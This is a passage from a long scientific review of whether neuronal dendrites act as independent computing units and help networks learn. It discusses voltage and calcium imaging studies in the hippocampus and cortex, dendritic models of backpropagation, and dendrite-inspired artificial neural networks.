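TwinProp shows that suitable synaptic settings exist in the model, but a living cell would still need a way to find them. Backpropagation through a twin requires an accurate copy of the cell, a measure of the error in its output and a separate correction for every synapse. A living neuron has no such copy. The model neuron's performance after this training is therefore an upper limit on what the same cell could learn through its own chemistry, to the extent that the training found the best settings.

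The learning rule of Bicknell and Häusser relies on signals that a synapse could plausibly detect, but it assumes that another system tracks the errors and signals whether the cell should strengthen or weaken its synapses. *Somato-dendritic Synaptic Plasticity and Error-backpropagation in Active Dendrites* (Schiess, Urbanczik and Senn, 2016) derives a rule that uses the timing of input spikes, dendritic spikes and output spikes, and shows that it can act as a biological version of backpropagation within one dendritic tree. *Local, calcium- and reward-based synaptic learning rule that enhances dendritic nonlinearities* (Khodadadi, Trpevski and colleagues, 2025) replaces the detailed error with a reward signal. In its model of a neuron from the striatum, a region involved in learning from reward, local calcium levels determine which synapses change, and the cell can learn to solve the feature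 binding problem.

These studies make it plausible that a neuron can learn simple combinations of features without backpropagation, but 10-bit parity is much harder. A reward signal indicates only whether the cell's answer was right, and a partial solution to parity helps little, because a rule that ignores even one of the ten inputs is right exactly half the time. It is also unclear how a brain might deliver more detailed error signals to many neurons at once.

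Repeated inputs raise a similar difficulty. If ten input fibres each made the usual four or so contacts, a neuron would have about 40 synapses with which to solve 10-bit parity, far fewer than the 11,264 connections in the 2011 model. Groups of neurons carrying the same signal could supply more contacts, but the extra neurons would then have to be counted as part of the solution. Parity also requires extra input to silence the cell as often as it excites it, so the circuit would need inhibitory neurons or a mechanism like the one Li and colleagues describe.

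Experiments on living cells have begun to test the simpler tasks. According to Techno-Science's *Biological neurons are more skilled at logic than expected*, French researchers used laser light to release glutamate onto isolated neurons. Some stimuli represented shapes and others colours. The neurons responded only when shape and colour stimuli occurred together in the required way, a problem that no single threshold unit can solve. Because the researchers controlled the stimulation, the experiment tested what a neuron can compute but not whether it could have learned the task.

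## Do dendrites compute independently in living animals?

In experiments on brain slices and isolated neurons, researchers choose which synapses to activate, and they often choose a pattern likely to produce a dendritic spike. A living brain may seldom activate synapses in such a pattern. In simulations by Eyal and colleagues, human dendritic branches needed about 20 active synapses within 20 micrometres to produce an NMDA spike. If this stretch held 40 synapses, each active at random once a second, an average of two would be active in any 50-millisecond window, and 20 would almost never be active together. NMDA spikes in living animals therefore depend on whether related inputs are close together on the branch and active at the same time. A slice has lost most of its normal input, so slice experiments cannot measure how often this happens.

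Dendrites may also behave differently in a living brain than in a slice. In *Voltage dynamics of cortical dendrites in vivo*, Wong-Campos, Park and colleagues (2026) point out that chemical signals and patterns of input vary with brain state, and that dendrites may conduct voltage differently in a living animal. In hippocampal slices, the same laboratory had found that back-propagating action potentials either set off a spike in the distant dendrites or failed on the way. In the cortex of living mice, it found that these action potentials varied continuously in size, although the difference in cell type may explain part of this.

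Models do not solve the problem, because modellers fit them mostly to recordings from slices and choose the inputs themselves. Eyal and colleagues found up to 25 independent NMDA spikes in a simulated human cell, but a living cell may never come near that number.

A branch can act as a subunit of the two-layer model only if its voltage sometimes differs from the voltage in the soma and in other branches. It must also combine its inputs nonlinearly, and the result must affect the cell's output. Recordings from living animals have mostly tested whether the voltages differ.

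### What calcium imaging shows and hides

For years, most of the evidence from behaving animals came from calcium imaging. Researchers make neurons produce a protein that glows more brightly when it binds calcium, which enters dendrites during large electrical events. *A dendrite-resolved, in vivo transfer function from spike patterns to dendritic Ca2+* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the calcium signal is about 100 times slower than the voltage changes that cause it. The review *Voltage imaging as a window into neural computation* notes that calcium imaging also misses small voltage changes, including the drops through which inhibition may block an input.

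Voltage imaging uses indicators whose brightness follows the voltage across the cell membrane within about a millisecond. To detect single spikes, the camera must take 500 to 1,000 frames per second, so each frame collects little light. The strong illumination also gradually destroys the indicator. Wu and colleagues typically recorded for ten minutes, and by the end the signal had faded to 71 percent of its original strength.

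Researchers recorded voltage and calcium at the same time in 12 neurons from CA2, a small region of the hippocampus, while nine mice walked along a virtual track. The dendrites largely shared voltage changes, but calcium often differed from branch to branch. When the soma fired a burst of four or more spikes on top of a lasting depolarisation, calcium rose in a distant branch only 46 percent of the time. In one pair of successive bursts, calcium entered one branch but not another during the first burst and did the reverse during the second, although the voltages in the two branches differed only slightly.

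The likely reason is that calcium channels open steeply once the voltage passes a threshold, so a branch just above the threshold fills with calcium while one just below it shows none. A simple threshold model based on the local voltage accounted for 88 percent of the variance in the calcium signals. Calcium also spreads slowly. Wong-Campos and colleagues calculate that it diffuses about 2 micrometres during a 100-millisecond event, while voltage spreads about 200 micrometres.

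Calcium imaging can therefore make branches look more electrically independent than they are. It can also miss electrical events. In the CA2 neurons, single output spikes produced a clear voltage change as far as 483 micrometres from the soma, but no detectable calcium signal there.

Wu and colleagues found electrical events confined to one branch and undetected at the soma. They counted 57 in two hours of recording, or about one every two minutes, all in four of the 12 cells. Calcium events at the soma were 23 times as frequent.

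Given these results, small differences in a mostly shared voltage could explain some of the variation seen in earlier calcium studies. In CA1, the most studied region of the hippocampus, the set of branches that became active along with the soma varied from one pass through a location to the next. Balind, Lükő and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct types of dendritic Ca2+ spikes in CA3 pyramidal neurons*, review the earlier work and describe local dendritic signals in awake animals as relatively rare. How common they were in CA1 depended on the part of the dendritic tree, the novelty of the surroundings, learning and the state of the brain. Local activity could also appear at a location before the cell itself began to respond there.

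### Dendrites that lead or lag in CA3

The strongest evidence for independence comes from CA3, a part of the hippocampus whose pyramidal neurons form many connections with one another. In *Parallel independent voltage computing along dendrites of CA3 pyramidal neurons* (*Science*, July 2026), Noguchi, Terada and colleagues imaged voltage along the dendrites and at the somas of these cells while mice searched virtual environments for water. They focused on place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular location.

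In familiar surroundings, the dendrites generally matched the soma, according to UT Southwestern's *Dendrites may be key to learning and memory, study suggests* (2026), an account from the university where the senior author, Attila Losonczy, works. Dendrites and soma came apart when the researchers changed the task. Mesa (2026), in *Dendrites compute independently of cell body*, describes which dendrites did what:

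- When the reward moved within a familiar environment, dendrites near the soma adjusted faster than those farther away. Some dendrites kept activity that reflected the old reward location after the soma had changed.
- When the whole environment was new, the distant dendrites changed first. The soma and nearby dendrites adopted the new pattern later.

If the distant dendrites only received a weakened copy of the soma's spikes, they could not continue to show a pattern after the soma had stopped showing it, or show one before the soma did. A slow measurement would not explain the results either, because it would make the dendrites appear to lag in both cases.

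Dendrites that had been active at the same locations during the task also stayed coordinated afterwards, during sharp-wave ripples. These are brief bursts of synchronised activity in the resting or sleeping hippocampus.

The abstract describes the dendritic tree as "multiple independent computational units," and UT Southwestern's account refers to "some" dendrites. Both support the claim that dendrites can act separately in a behaving animal, but neither gives the number of units in a cell or how much of the time they act separately. They also omit the number of neurons recorded and the share of dendrites whose activity differed from the soma's.

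The recordings measure where and when dendrites are active, which is different from computational capacity. A branch that prefers a different location from the soma might be one of three units or one of 30, and its preference does not show how it combines its inputs. Some public claims go further than the recordings. In Scientific American's *Neuroscientists have vastly underestimated brain cells' computing power*, Losonczy said that dendrites "dramatically expand" the computational capacity of neurons, and Antonio Fernandez-Ruiz, a Cornell neuroscientist who did not take part in the study, compared a neuron to a neural network.

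### Did the dendrites compute the change or inherit it?

Gabrielle Girardeau of Inserm, the French medical research institute, told Mesa that the mechanism remains unclear. CA3 neurons connect to one another so densely that some of what looks like independent computation in one cell's dendrites could come from the surrounding network.

Suppose 50 other neurons have already learned to fire at a new location and they contact the distant dendrites of the recorded cell. Those dendrites will depolarise when the mouse reaches that location, even if the input is still too weak to make the cell fire. A passive dendrite would do the same. The dendrites would change before the soma, but the other neurons would have done the computing, and the recorded cell might only be adding up its inputs. Similarly, inputs that still reflect an old reward location could keep a distant dendrite active there.

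A neuron's position in the CA3 network seems to affect how it represents space. Kong, Zabeh and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Connectivity Shapes Spatial Coding in Hippocampal CA3 Subregions*, found that neurons towards one end of CA3 had stable, general representations, while those towards the other end had changeable, context-dependent ones. A dendrite could inherit either kind from the cells that contact it, which makes Girardeau's explanation plausible. However, Kong and colleagues compared neurons in different parts of CA3, not the inputs to different dendrites.

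CA3 dendrites can also amplify their inputs. Makara and Magee (2013), in *Variable Dendritic Integration in Hippocampal CA3 Pyramidal Neurons*, stimulated thin dendrites in slices and found that the response to synchronous inputs was much larger than the sum of the individual responses, mainly because of NMDA receptors. The same amplification might have occurred when Losonczy's mice entered a new environment, but the slice experiments cannot show that it did. Losonczy told Mesa that his group is looking for a flexible mechanism that could connect local clusters of synapses to the soma and disconnect them.

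Calcium imaging of CA3 neurons has mostly found agreement between dendrites and soma. Balind and colleagues recorded 34 active cells in 15 mice that were learning, or had already learned, to find water in two virtual corridors. In every dendrite they could compare with its soma, calcium signals tended to be larger when the soma's were larger, but this relationship weakened with distance from the soma. *Sub-cellular population imaging tools reveal stable apical dendrites in hippocampal area CA3* (Moore, Rashid and colleagues, 2023) reports that both apical and basal dendrites responded to particular locations much as the soma did.

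Balind and colleagues also saw fast calcium events that were much larger in a dendrite than at the soma, which they interpreted as spikes that started in the dendrite. The soma was often more active for a while afterwards, but this increase was not tied to any particular location. The dendritic spikes may have made the cell more excitable, but a general increase in input could equally have caused both the spikes and the later activity.

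### Mostly shared voltage in the cortex

Wong-Campos and colleagues reached a different conclusion in the barrel cortex, which processes touch from a mouse's whiskers. They used two cameras focused at different depths to record pyramidal neurons in layers 2 and 3. To compare branches, they recorded three to five apical dendrites per cell at the same time in seven mice that were either anaesthetised or quietly awake.

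They measured how closely the voltages in two branches rose and fell together between output spikes. A correlation of 1 would mean that the changes were exactly proportional, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Random noise in the images lowers any measured correlation, so they also calculated the highest value they could have obtained if the true voltages had been identical. The results for branches more than 300 micrometres apart were:

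| State | Measured correlation | Highest value the noise allows | Measured value divided by highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthetised | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Awake | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.59 |

The last column is a rough estimate of the correlation without random noise. Squaring it gives the share of one branch's variation that can be predicted linearly from the other, about 60 percent under anaesthesia and 35 percent in awake mice. Wong-Campos and colleagues describe the voltage as largely shared in both states, but the estimate for awake mice is low enough to allow considerable differences between distant branches. Uncorrected movement could have made the branches look more different than they were. Stray light from elsewhere in the cell could have made them look more alike, but it contributed about 9 percent of the dendritic signal, too little to produce most of the correlation.

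The researchers also looked for brief spikes in one branch that did not appear at the soma or in the other branches. In awake mice, these occurred 3.25 times a minute on average, compared with 77 back-propagating action potentials a minute. None of the local spikes peaked just before an output spike, so they found no sign that any had triggered one.

Local spikes may be more frequent across a whole cell than the recorded rate of 3.25 per minute suggests. This part of the study recorded from 28 dendrites in nine neurons, about three per neuron. If 3.25 per minute is the total for those three, and the other dendrites behave similarly, a neuron with 30 dendrites would produce about 30 local spikes a minute. The evidence that local spikes never trigger output spikes is also limited. If the recordings amounted to about one minute per neuron, they captured roughly 30 local spikes. Even if none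 of those 30 triggered an output spike, local spikes could still do so up to about 10 percent of the time, at 95 percent confidence.

These spikes lasted less than 5 milliseconds, so the count leaves out NMDA spikes, which last at least ten times as long. Puffs of air on the whiskers produced a depolarisation that lasted about 400 milliseconds and affected the dendrites and the soma together. Wong-Campos and colleagues suggest that NMDA spikes may have contributed, though continuing input could also explain it. They also cite experiments in living rodents in which strong current injected through an electrode produced local plateau potentials. Dendrites in a living brain can therefore produce such events, but the usual inputs may not be strong or concentrated enough to trigger them.

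### Similar voltages do not make one unit

Branches can have similar voltages because electrical signals spread easily between them or because they receive similar inputs. To distinguish between these explanations, Wong-Campos and colleagues made the neurons sensitive to light and stimulated individual branches. The response stayed mostly in the stimulated branch, so they concluded that the branches had similar voltages mainly because they received similar inputs.

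*Highly attenuated dendritic propagation of isolated synaptic potentials in vivo* (2026) combined voltage imaging of dendrites with electrode recordings at the soma in the same part of the cortex in living mice, and also found that isolated synaptic signals lost most of their strength as they spread. On a smaller scale, in *Voltage compartmentalization in dendritic spines in vivo*, Cornejo, Ofer and Yuste found that spines and dendrites depolarised together during action potentials but that spines could have different voltages at other times.

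The similarity between branches therefore cannot show that they form one computational unit. Wong-Campos and colleagues cite electrode recordings in which the voltages of neighbouring neurons in lightly anaesthetised rats had a correlation of about 0.75, close to the 0.73 between distant branches of a single neuron in their own anaesthetised mice. Two neurons are separate units even if their voltages rise and fall together. But if all of a neuron's branches usually receive similar inputs, the neuron has little opportunity to use their ability to act separately.

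Back-propagating action potentials gave better evidence for a large apical compartment. Their size varied from spike to spike, and this variation had a correlation of 0.60 between branches across the dendritic tree, with no detectable fall over distance. The correlation between the soma and dendrites more than 200 micrometres away was only 0.24. The distant apical dendrites therefore behaved like one unit partly separate from the soma. The experimenters triggered these spikes with light at the soma, so similar synaptic inputs are a less likely explanation for the correlation between branches.

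### Two or three compartments in CA1

Voltage imaging in CA1 produced a similar result. Researchers implanted a small prism in the brains of mice to record neurons from their basal to their apical dendrites while the mice navigated in virtual reality. Despite the many branches, two or three compartments accounted for most of the voltage changes: the basal dendrites, the soma and the apical dendrites.

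Fast dendritic spikes almost always began as back-propagating action potentials, so they were mainly a consequence of output spikes. Some set off slower plateau potentials in the apical dendrites, which then drove bursts of output spikes. The dendrites therefore affected the cell's output mostly through one large apical compartment. The researchers propose that these dendritic events mainly serve learning. If two or three compartments were typical of pyramidal neurons, the two-layer model would need only a few artificial units per cell.

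The number of compartments depends on how much of the signal they have to explain. In the cortical recordings, 3.25 local spikes a minute, each lasting up to 5 milliseconds, would occupy at most 0.03 percent of the time, so a description that left them out would fit the voltage almost as well. But brief events can still matter. The cell's entire output consists of 77 spikes a minute, which at 2 milliseconds each occupy only about 0.26 percent of the time. A low count of compartments therefore shows that branches usually share a voltage, but rare local events could still be important.

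Other voltage recordings from CA1 found much more local activity. In one experiment, researchers scanned about 40 spots on each cell one after another while mice ran on a treadmill or rested. They detected 1.4 fast events per second in the apical tuft and 0.67 at the soma. Even if every output spike reached the tuft, more than half of the tuft events must have started in the dendrites, unless many were false detections. The researchers took 440 samples per second, so one false detection per 1,000 samples would add 0.44 events per second, more than half of the difference between the tuft and the soma.

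In the same experiment, location preferences differed within individual cells. In cells whose somas had no preferred location, about a third of the recorded dendritic segments did. Segments on the same branch had more similar preferences than segments on different branches. When the researchers used light to give the soma a preferred location, the dendrites' preferences became more alike. However, the researchers could not distinguish a local spike from a back-propagating action potential with their scanning method. More recent CA1 recordings, taken from dendrites and soma together and corrected for movement, also showed that isolated dendritic events were common. Results differ even within CA1, so cell type cannot explain all of the disagreement.

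### What could reconcile the results?

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Cells | Conditions | Dendrites sampled and signal | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CA3 | Familiar, altered and new virtual environments | Dendrites near and far from the soma; voltage | Agreement in familiar surroundings; distant dendrites lagged or led after a change |
| CA3 | Learning and navigating virtual corridors | Apical dendrites up to about 400 micrometres away; calcium | Mostly in step with the soma, less so with distance |
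| CA2 | Walking along a virtual track | Soma to apical tuft; voltage and calcium | Shared voltage, more varied calcium, rare local events |
| CA1, imaged through a prism | Navigating a virtual environment | Basal to apical dendrites; voltage | Two or three compartments |
| Cortex, layers 2 and 3 | Anaesthetised or quietly awake, with some whisker stimulation | Several apical dendrites at a time; voltage | Mostly shared voltage; no local spikes seen to trigger output |

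A change in the surroundings is the most promising explanation. Noguchi and colleagues also found that dendrites and soma were active together in familiar environments, and their activity diverged only when the mice had something new to learn. The mice in the cortical study had no task, and Wong-Campos and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other behaviours or brain states. They point to calcium recordings in which the apical dendrites of similar neurons became less closely linked to the soma during rapid eye movement sleep. If learning is the main factor, activity in cortical dendrites should also diverge from activity in the soma when a mouse learns a new task.

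The studies also measure different kinds of similarity. Wong-Campos and colleagues compared voltage from moment to moment, while Noguchi and colleagues compared where the animal was when the dendrites and soma were active. Suppose two branches share large voltage fluctuations throughout a run, but one also receives a small extra input whenever the animal reaches a certain location. Their voltages will be highly correlated, but averaging over many runs will reveal a location preference in only one of them, so both findings could be true of the same neuron.

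Cell type probably matters as well. In slices, the distant apical dendrites of CA3 neurons can start an unusually fast kind of calcium spike, which may help them act separately. But the shape of the dendritic tree does not reliably predict whether branches act separately. Wu and colleagues chose CA2 neurons partly because their apical dendrites divide close to the soma, which should make separate signals more likely, yet they found that the branches mostly shared a voltage.

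Wong-Campos and colleagues may have missed some dendritic independence in the cortex because they recorded apical dendrites, whereas basal dendrites receive most of the incoming sensory signals. If separate branches combine sensory features, the basal dendrites would be a good place to look.

The studies also used different equipment. The cortical and CA2 studies both come from Adam Cohen's laboratory at Harvard and use the same voltage indicator, Voltron2, with cameras that record all the selected dendrites at once. Noguchi and colleagues used a scanning microscope and noise-removal software. Noise at individual spots tends to make dendrites look independent, and stray light tends to make them look alike. Random noise might create isolated events, but it is unlikely to make distant dendrites consistently lag after a change of reward and lead after a change of environment.

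### An experiment that could decide

A direct test would use the same method to study CA3 and cortical neurons while mice moved from a familiar environment to a new one. It would record the soma and many branches simultaneously, including basal dendrites, and define local events the same way in both cell types. If branches in both cell types acted independently only in the new environment, behaviour would explain much of the disagreement. If only the CA3 branches acted independently, cell type would be the better explanation.

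The experiment would also have to measure the inputs to answer Girardeau's objection. Researchers could image both the glutamate reaching a distant branch and the branch's voltage. If the voltage followed the total input, the branch would be passing on what the network had computed. If it rose sharply only when several inputs arrived together, the branch would be combining them itself. Even then, its inputs might already contain most of the information about the new location.

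Researchers could use light to suppress a distant branch that normally changes before the soma as the mouse enters a new environment. If the soma still adopted the new pattern just as quickly, the branch would not have been driving the change. If the soma failed to adopt the pattern, the branch would have been necessary, though researchers would have to show that the light had not made the whole cell less excitable.

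Recording enough of the tree at sufficient speed is still difficult. In *DENDRO*, Antin, Park and colleagues (2025) say that fast imaging of an entire dendritic tree had remained out of reach. Their method reconstructs the voltage throughout the tree by combining a three-dimensional map of the cell with two-dimensional voltage videos. *Designer indicators for two-photon recording of subthreshold voltage dynamics* reports simultaneous voltage recordings from 16 layer 5 neurons, whose somas lie deep in the cortex, and 44 of their upper dendrites in four mice. The microscope took an image every 14 to 50 milliseconds, which is fast enough to follow plateau potentials but too slow to track sodium spikes.

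## Do dendrites help networks learn?

Dendritic events may matter more for changing a neuron's synapses than for producing its next output spike. The researchers who found only two or three compartments in CA1 proposed this, and recordings of CA2 neurons by Wu, Lee and colleagues also suggest it. Calcium is the main link between electrical activity in a dendrite and lasting changes in its synapses. In the distant dendrites of the CA2 neurons, almost all the calcium entered during bursts of output spikes that travelled back from the soma, so it was mostly a sign that the cell had fired.

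The branches still influenced where the calcium entered. When a burst raised calcium in a distant branch, that branch had usually been more strongly depolarised during the previous 100 milliseconds. Synapses on a branch that was active just before the cell fired would therefore receive a stronger trigger for change. However, the correlation was weak, and the experiment did not measure synaptic strength.

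Dendrites can also guide learning without the soma. In their 2021 review, Chavlis and Poirazi cite experiments in which synapses changed without the cell firing. Synapses that are active together tend to gather on the same branch, which would more often produce the clustered input that NMDA spikes require. According to *The plasticity of pyramidal neurons in the behaving brain*, a 2024 review, strengthening the synapses of CA1 neurons also makes the nearby dendrite more excitable. Learning can therefore change a branch's activation function as well as its weights.

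### Learning from a single plateau

The clearest example of a dendritic event causing a cell to learn comes from the hippocampus. Bittner and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioral time scale synaptic plasticity underlies CA1 place fields*, recorded CA1 neurons in mice running on a track. When a cell produced a plateau potential at some point on the track, it could begin to fire around that location on later laps, sometimes after a single plateau. The researchers could also create a place field, the region in which a place cell fires, by injecting current to trigger plateaus at a chosen location.

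The plateau strengthens synapses that were active up to several seconds before or after it, even if they did not help cause it. The usual rules for synaptic learning require the cells on either side of a synapse to be active within tens of milliseconds of each other. If a mouse runs at 25 centimetres per second, an input that was active two seconds before the plateau represents a place half a metre back along the track. The new place field can therefore start well before the location of the plateau, so the cell's firing predicts what comes next. Bittner and colleagues named this form of learning behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity.

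A plateau also drives a burst of output spikes, so it affects both the cell's current output and its future responses. A cell that needs a plateau to compute each answer must produce plateaus constantly, while one plateau can set the synapses that the cell then uses on hundreds of laps. The rarity of dendritic events is therefore a weaker objection to a role in learning than to a role in moment-to-moment computation.

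### The credit-assignment problem

A plateau determines when a cell changes its synapses, but a large network also needs a way to select which cells should change theirs. When a mouse reaches for food and misses, millions of neurons have contributed to the movement, but most of their synapses did not cause the miss. Working out how each synapse should change to improve the result is called the credit-assignment problem.

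Artificial networks solve it with backpropagation. Each unit i in a hidden layer receives an error δᵢ, calculated from the errors of the units it feeds:

δᵢ = f′(uᵢ) · Σₖ wₖᵢδₖ

Here uᵢ is the unit's weighted sum, f′ is the slope of its activation function at that sum, and wₖᵢ is the weight of its connection to unit k in the next layer. The weight from input j to unit i then changes in proportion to −δᵢxⱼ. This change makes the unit respond less to the same inputs if its output increased the error, and more if its output reduced the error.

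Copying this procedure in a brain raises two difficulties. The errors would have to travel backwards through connections with the same strengths as the forward ones. Hu and colleagues note that biologists consider such symmetric connections implausible. The errors would also have to stay separate from the ordinary signals the cell is processing. A computer keeps them separate by running the forward and backward calculations at different times, but the brain has no known equivalent.

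A simpler scheme would broadcast one reward signal to every neuron. This can work, but learning is slow because the signal is the same for all of them, so each neuron's contribution has to be estimated by trial and error.

### Feedback through the apical dendrites

Several models use the pyramidal neuron's shape to keep the two kinds of signal apart. Sensory input arrives mainly at the basal dendrites and feedback mainly at the apical ones, so the apical dendrites could carry the instructions. Payeur and colleagues (2021), in *Burst-dependent synaptic plasticity can coordinate learning in hierarchical circuits*, built such a model around bursts. They count a single spike and a burst each as one "event", and learning proceeds as follows:

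1. Input to the basal dendrites and soma determines how many events the neuron produces.
2. Neurons at a higher level send feedback to its apical dendrites.
3. The feedback changes the share of events that are bursts, because a back-propagating action potential is more likely to set off a calcium spike when the apical dendrites are already depolarised.
4. The synapses that carry the bottom-up input compare the number of bursts with the usual number. They strengthen if there are more bursts than usual and weaken if there are fewer.
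5. The bursts also pass down to the apical dendrites of neurons at the next level below, where they serve as feedback in turn.

The learning rule for the synapse from neuron j to neuron i has roughly the form

Δwᵢⱼ = η · (Bᵢ − P̄ᵢEᵢ) · xⱼ

where Bᵢ is the number of bursts, Eᵢ the number of events, P̄ᵢ the recent average share of events that were bursts, xⱼ the recent activity of the input and η the speed of learning. Suppose a neuron produces ten events and 20 percent of them are normally bursts. If feedback raises the number of bursts to three, the bracket is 3 − 2 = 1, and the active inputs become stronger. If feedback lowers it to one, the bracket is −1 and they become weaker. The number of events is ten in both cases, so the instruction need not disturb the message that the neuron sends upwards.

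For this to work, the synapses have to separate the two messages. Synapses that weaken quickly during rapid firing respond about equally to a single spike and a burst, so they can carry the event count up. Synapses that grow stronger during rapid firing respond mostly to bursts, so they can carry the feedback down. The cortex has both kinds.

Earlier models obtained the error in other ways. In *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* (2017), Guerguiev, Lillicrap and Richards first let the network respond to an image by itself, then imposed the correct answer on its output. The difference between a neuron's apical plateau potentials in the two phases determined how the neuron changed. According to Chavlis and Poirazi, the network learned to categorise images better than one with a single layer. The model in *Dendritic cortical microcircuits approximate the backpropagation algorithm*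 (Sacramento and colleagues, 2018) has no separate phases. Its inhibitory neurons learn to cancel the feedback that the apical dendrites normally receive. When the output is wrong, the feedback changes and the inhibition no longer matches it, so the remaining voltage in the apical dendrite represents the error.

The model in *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* (2025) similarly subtracts local inhibition from feedback. Its design is based on the hippocampal experiments, which suggest that feedback from the cortex supplies a target and that calcium spikes in the apical dendrites carry out the change.

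### How much of this has anyone measured?

The hardest part to test in an animal is whether each neuron receives its own instruction, because researchers rarely know what a given neuron should do. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) solved this by designing a task in which they decided what effect certain neurons would have. In each of six mice, they chose two groups of layer 5 neurons, with four or five neurons per group, and linked them to a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in one group, P+, turned the pattern towards a rewarded angle, and activity in the other, P−, turned it away. The mice learned to obtain the reward, and over two weeks the P− neurons became less active while the activity of the P+ neurons stayed about the same.

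The researchers recorded calcium near the soma and in the distant part of the apical dendrite. Events in the two places usually coincided, so the researchers fitted a line that predicted the size of the dendritic signal from the size of the somatic one. Relative to this prediction, the dendritic signals of P+ neurons were larger while the error was shrinking, and those of P− neurons were larger while it was growing. A single broadcast signal should push both groups in the same direction. All six mice showed the opposing pattern, and it remained when the comparison included only neurons whose somatic activity was the same in both conditions.

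The signals were weak. Activity in the surrounding network predicted the size of the dendritic deviation in only about a fifth of 466 neurons. In those neurons, it correctly classified 61 percent of events as larger or smaller than expected, against 50 percent for guessing. By combining neurons, the researchers could predict whether a trial would succeed with 57 percent accuracy. Unlike the errors in standard backpropagation, the signals tracked whether the error was rising or falling rather than how large it was.

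Francioni and colleagues then used light to activate inhibitory neurons that target the apical dendrites. The task-related signals disappeared and the mice failed to learn normally. This is the best evidence so far that learning depends on activity in the apical dendrites. However, the inhibition also made calcium events in the cells less frequent overall, which might have impaired learning by itself. The researchers say they do not know where the signals come from, or to what extent they instruct synapses rather than help with the current computation. *Nature* published a later version of the paper in 2026. According to MIT, where the group works, neuroscientists had doubted that brains could tailor signals so precisely to individual neurons.

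The evidence for each part of the dendritic solution is therefore uneven:

| Part of the solution | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Apical input and an output spike together produce a burst | Recordings in slices |
| A plateau changes synapses active within seconds of it | Recordings in the hippocampus, in slices and living mice |
| Apical dendrites receive signals that depend on the neuron's role in a task | Calcium recordings in one area of mouse cortex |
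| Those signals change the right synapses | Models; suppression of apical dendrites impairs learning |
| Bursts carry instructions down through several levels | Models |

The cortex may not approximate backpropagation at all. In a rival theory, target learning, feedback pushes neurons towards the desired activity, and their synapses change until the neurons need less pushing. *Target learning rather than backpropagation explains learning in the mammalian neocortex* (de Haan, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2025) compared predictions of both theories with recordings from slices and from the visual cortex of living mice, and found that target learning fitted better. This result has been reported only in a conference abstract, which gives no figures. Both theories can use the apical dendrites, so evidence for either would not rule out a role for dendrites in learning.

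Dendritic learning rules also have to work well enough to explain what animals learn. *Dendritic Localized Learning* (2025) trained small image networks with a local dendritic rule and with backpropagation. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, the dendritic rule reached 38.6 percent accuracy and backpropagation 44.5 percent. On the harder Tiny-ImageNet, the figures were 17.1 and 21.4 percent. Artificial networks can already use backpropagation, so a good dendritic substitute would explain how brains learn but would not make artificial networks more accurate. It could still help on chips where sending errors across the whole network takes a lot of time or energy.

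### Artificial networks built like dendritic trees

Engineers can also keep backpropagation and borrow only the structure of dendrites. Chavlis and Poirazi (2024) made the best-known recent attempt in *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning*, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025. Their network has a hidden layer of dendrites, a hidden layer of somas and an output layer. Each dendrite receives input from just 16 pixels and connects to one soma. In the most efficient version, the 16 pixels come from one small patch of the image. The comparison network has the same number of layers and units, but every unit connects to every unit in the next layer.

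The restricted wiring removes most of the parameters. The fully connected network that did best on the Fashion-MNIST clothing images had hidden layers of 2,048 and 512 units. With 784 input pixels and ten output categories, it had about 2.66 million weights and biases. A dendritic network with 2,048 dendrites and 512 somas would have about 42,500, or one sixty-third as many. Chavlis and Poirazi report that, across five image datasets, dendritic networks matched the best accuracy of the fully connected ones with one tenth to one thousandth of the parameters.

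Their highest accuracies were closer together. The table includes a version in which every dendrite receives the whole image:

| Images | Dendrites see small patches | Dendrites see whole image | Fully connected network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.5% | 98.5% | 98.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 90.3% | 90.2% | 89.3% |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 91.9% | 90.6% | 91.6% |
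| EMNIST (letters and digits) | 83.2% | 84.1% | 83.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 57.0% | 60.1% | 49.1% |

The lead is large only on CIFAR-10, where the fully connected network was badly overfitted, meaning that it had learned accidental details of its training images. Its average loss on new images was 2.05. Loss is a penalty that is highest for confident mistakes, and a network that gave all ten categories equal probability would have a loss of 2.30 while being right only 10 percent of the time. The fully connected network was right about half the time, so its loss was this high because it was far too confident when it was wrong. Chavlis and Poirazi tried standard remedies for overfitting, including dropout and early stopping, and found that these helped less than the dendritic wiring did. Still, 60 percent accuracy is far below the more than 90 percent that ordinary convolutional networks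 reach on the same photographs.

The dendritic networks had a clearer advantage when training presented one category at a time, which tends to make networks forget earlier categories. They reached up to 59.7 percent accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, against 28.5 percent for the fully connected network. But having fewer parameters did not speed up the calculations. Standard software stores the missing connections as zeros and has to reset them to zero after every training step, which adds operations.

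### Sparse wiring or an added nonlinearity?

These results provide little evidence about dendritic nonlinearity, because both networks have two hidden layers of units with the same activation function, a leaky ReLU, and differ only in which connections exist. When every dendrite received the whole image, the dendritic network no longer needed fewer parameters than the other network to reach a given accuracy.

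Chavlis and Poirazi also tested networks with equally sparse but random internal connections. When given the same selection of pixels, these performed closer to the dendritic networks but still trailed them. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having few connections and from giving each unit a patch of neighbouring pixels, as convolutional networks also do. *Brain network science modelling of sparse neural networks enables Transformers and LLMs* (2025) reports that sparse networks without dendritic trees outperformed fully connected ones on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and EMNIST. These networks had 1 percent of the possible connections and repeatedly replaced some of them during training.

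Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, tested the nonlinearity separately and at a much larger scale. Poirazi is one of the co-authors. They replaced the units of ResNet-18, a standard image network, with units that have K branches:

h = σ(w₁·x + b₁) + σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + σ(w_K·x + b_K)

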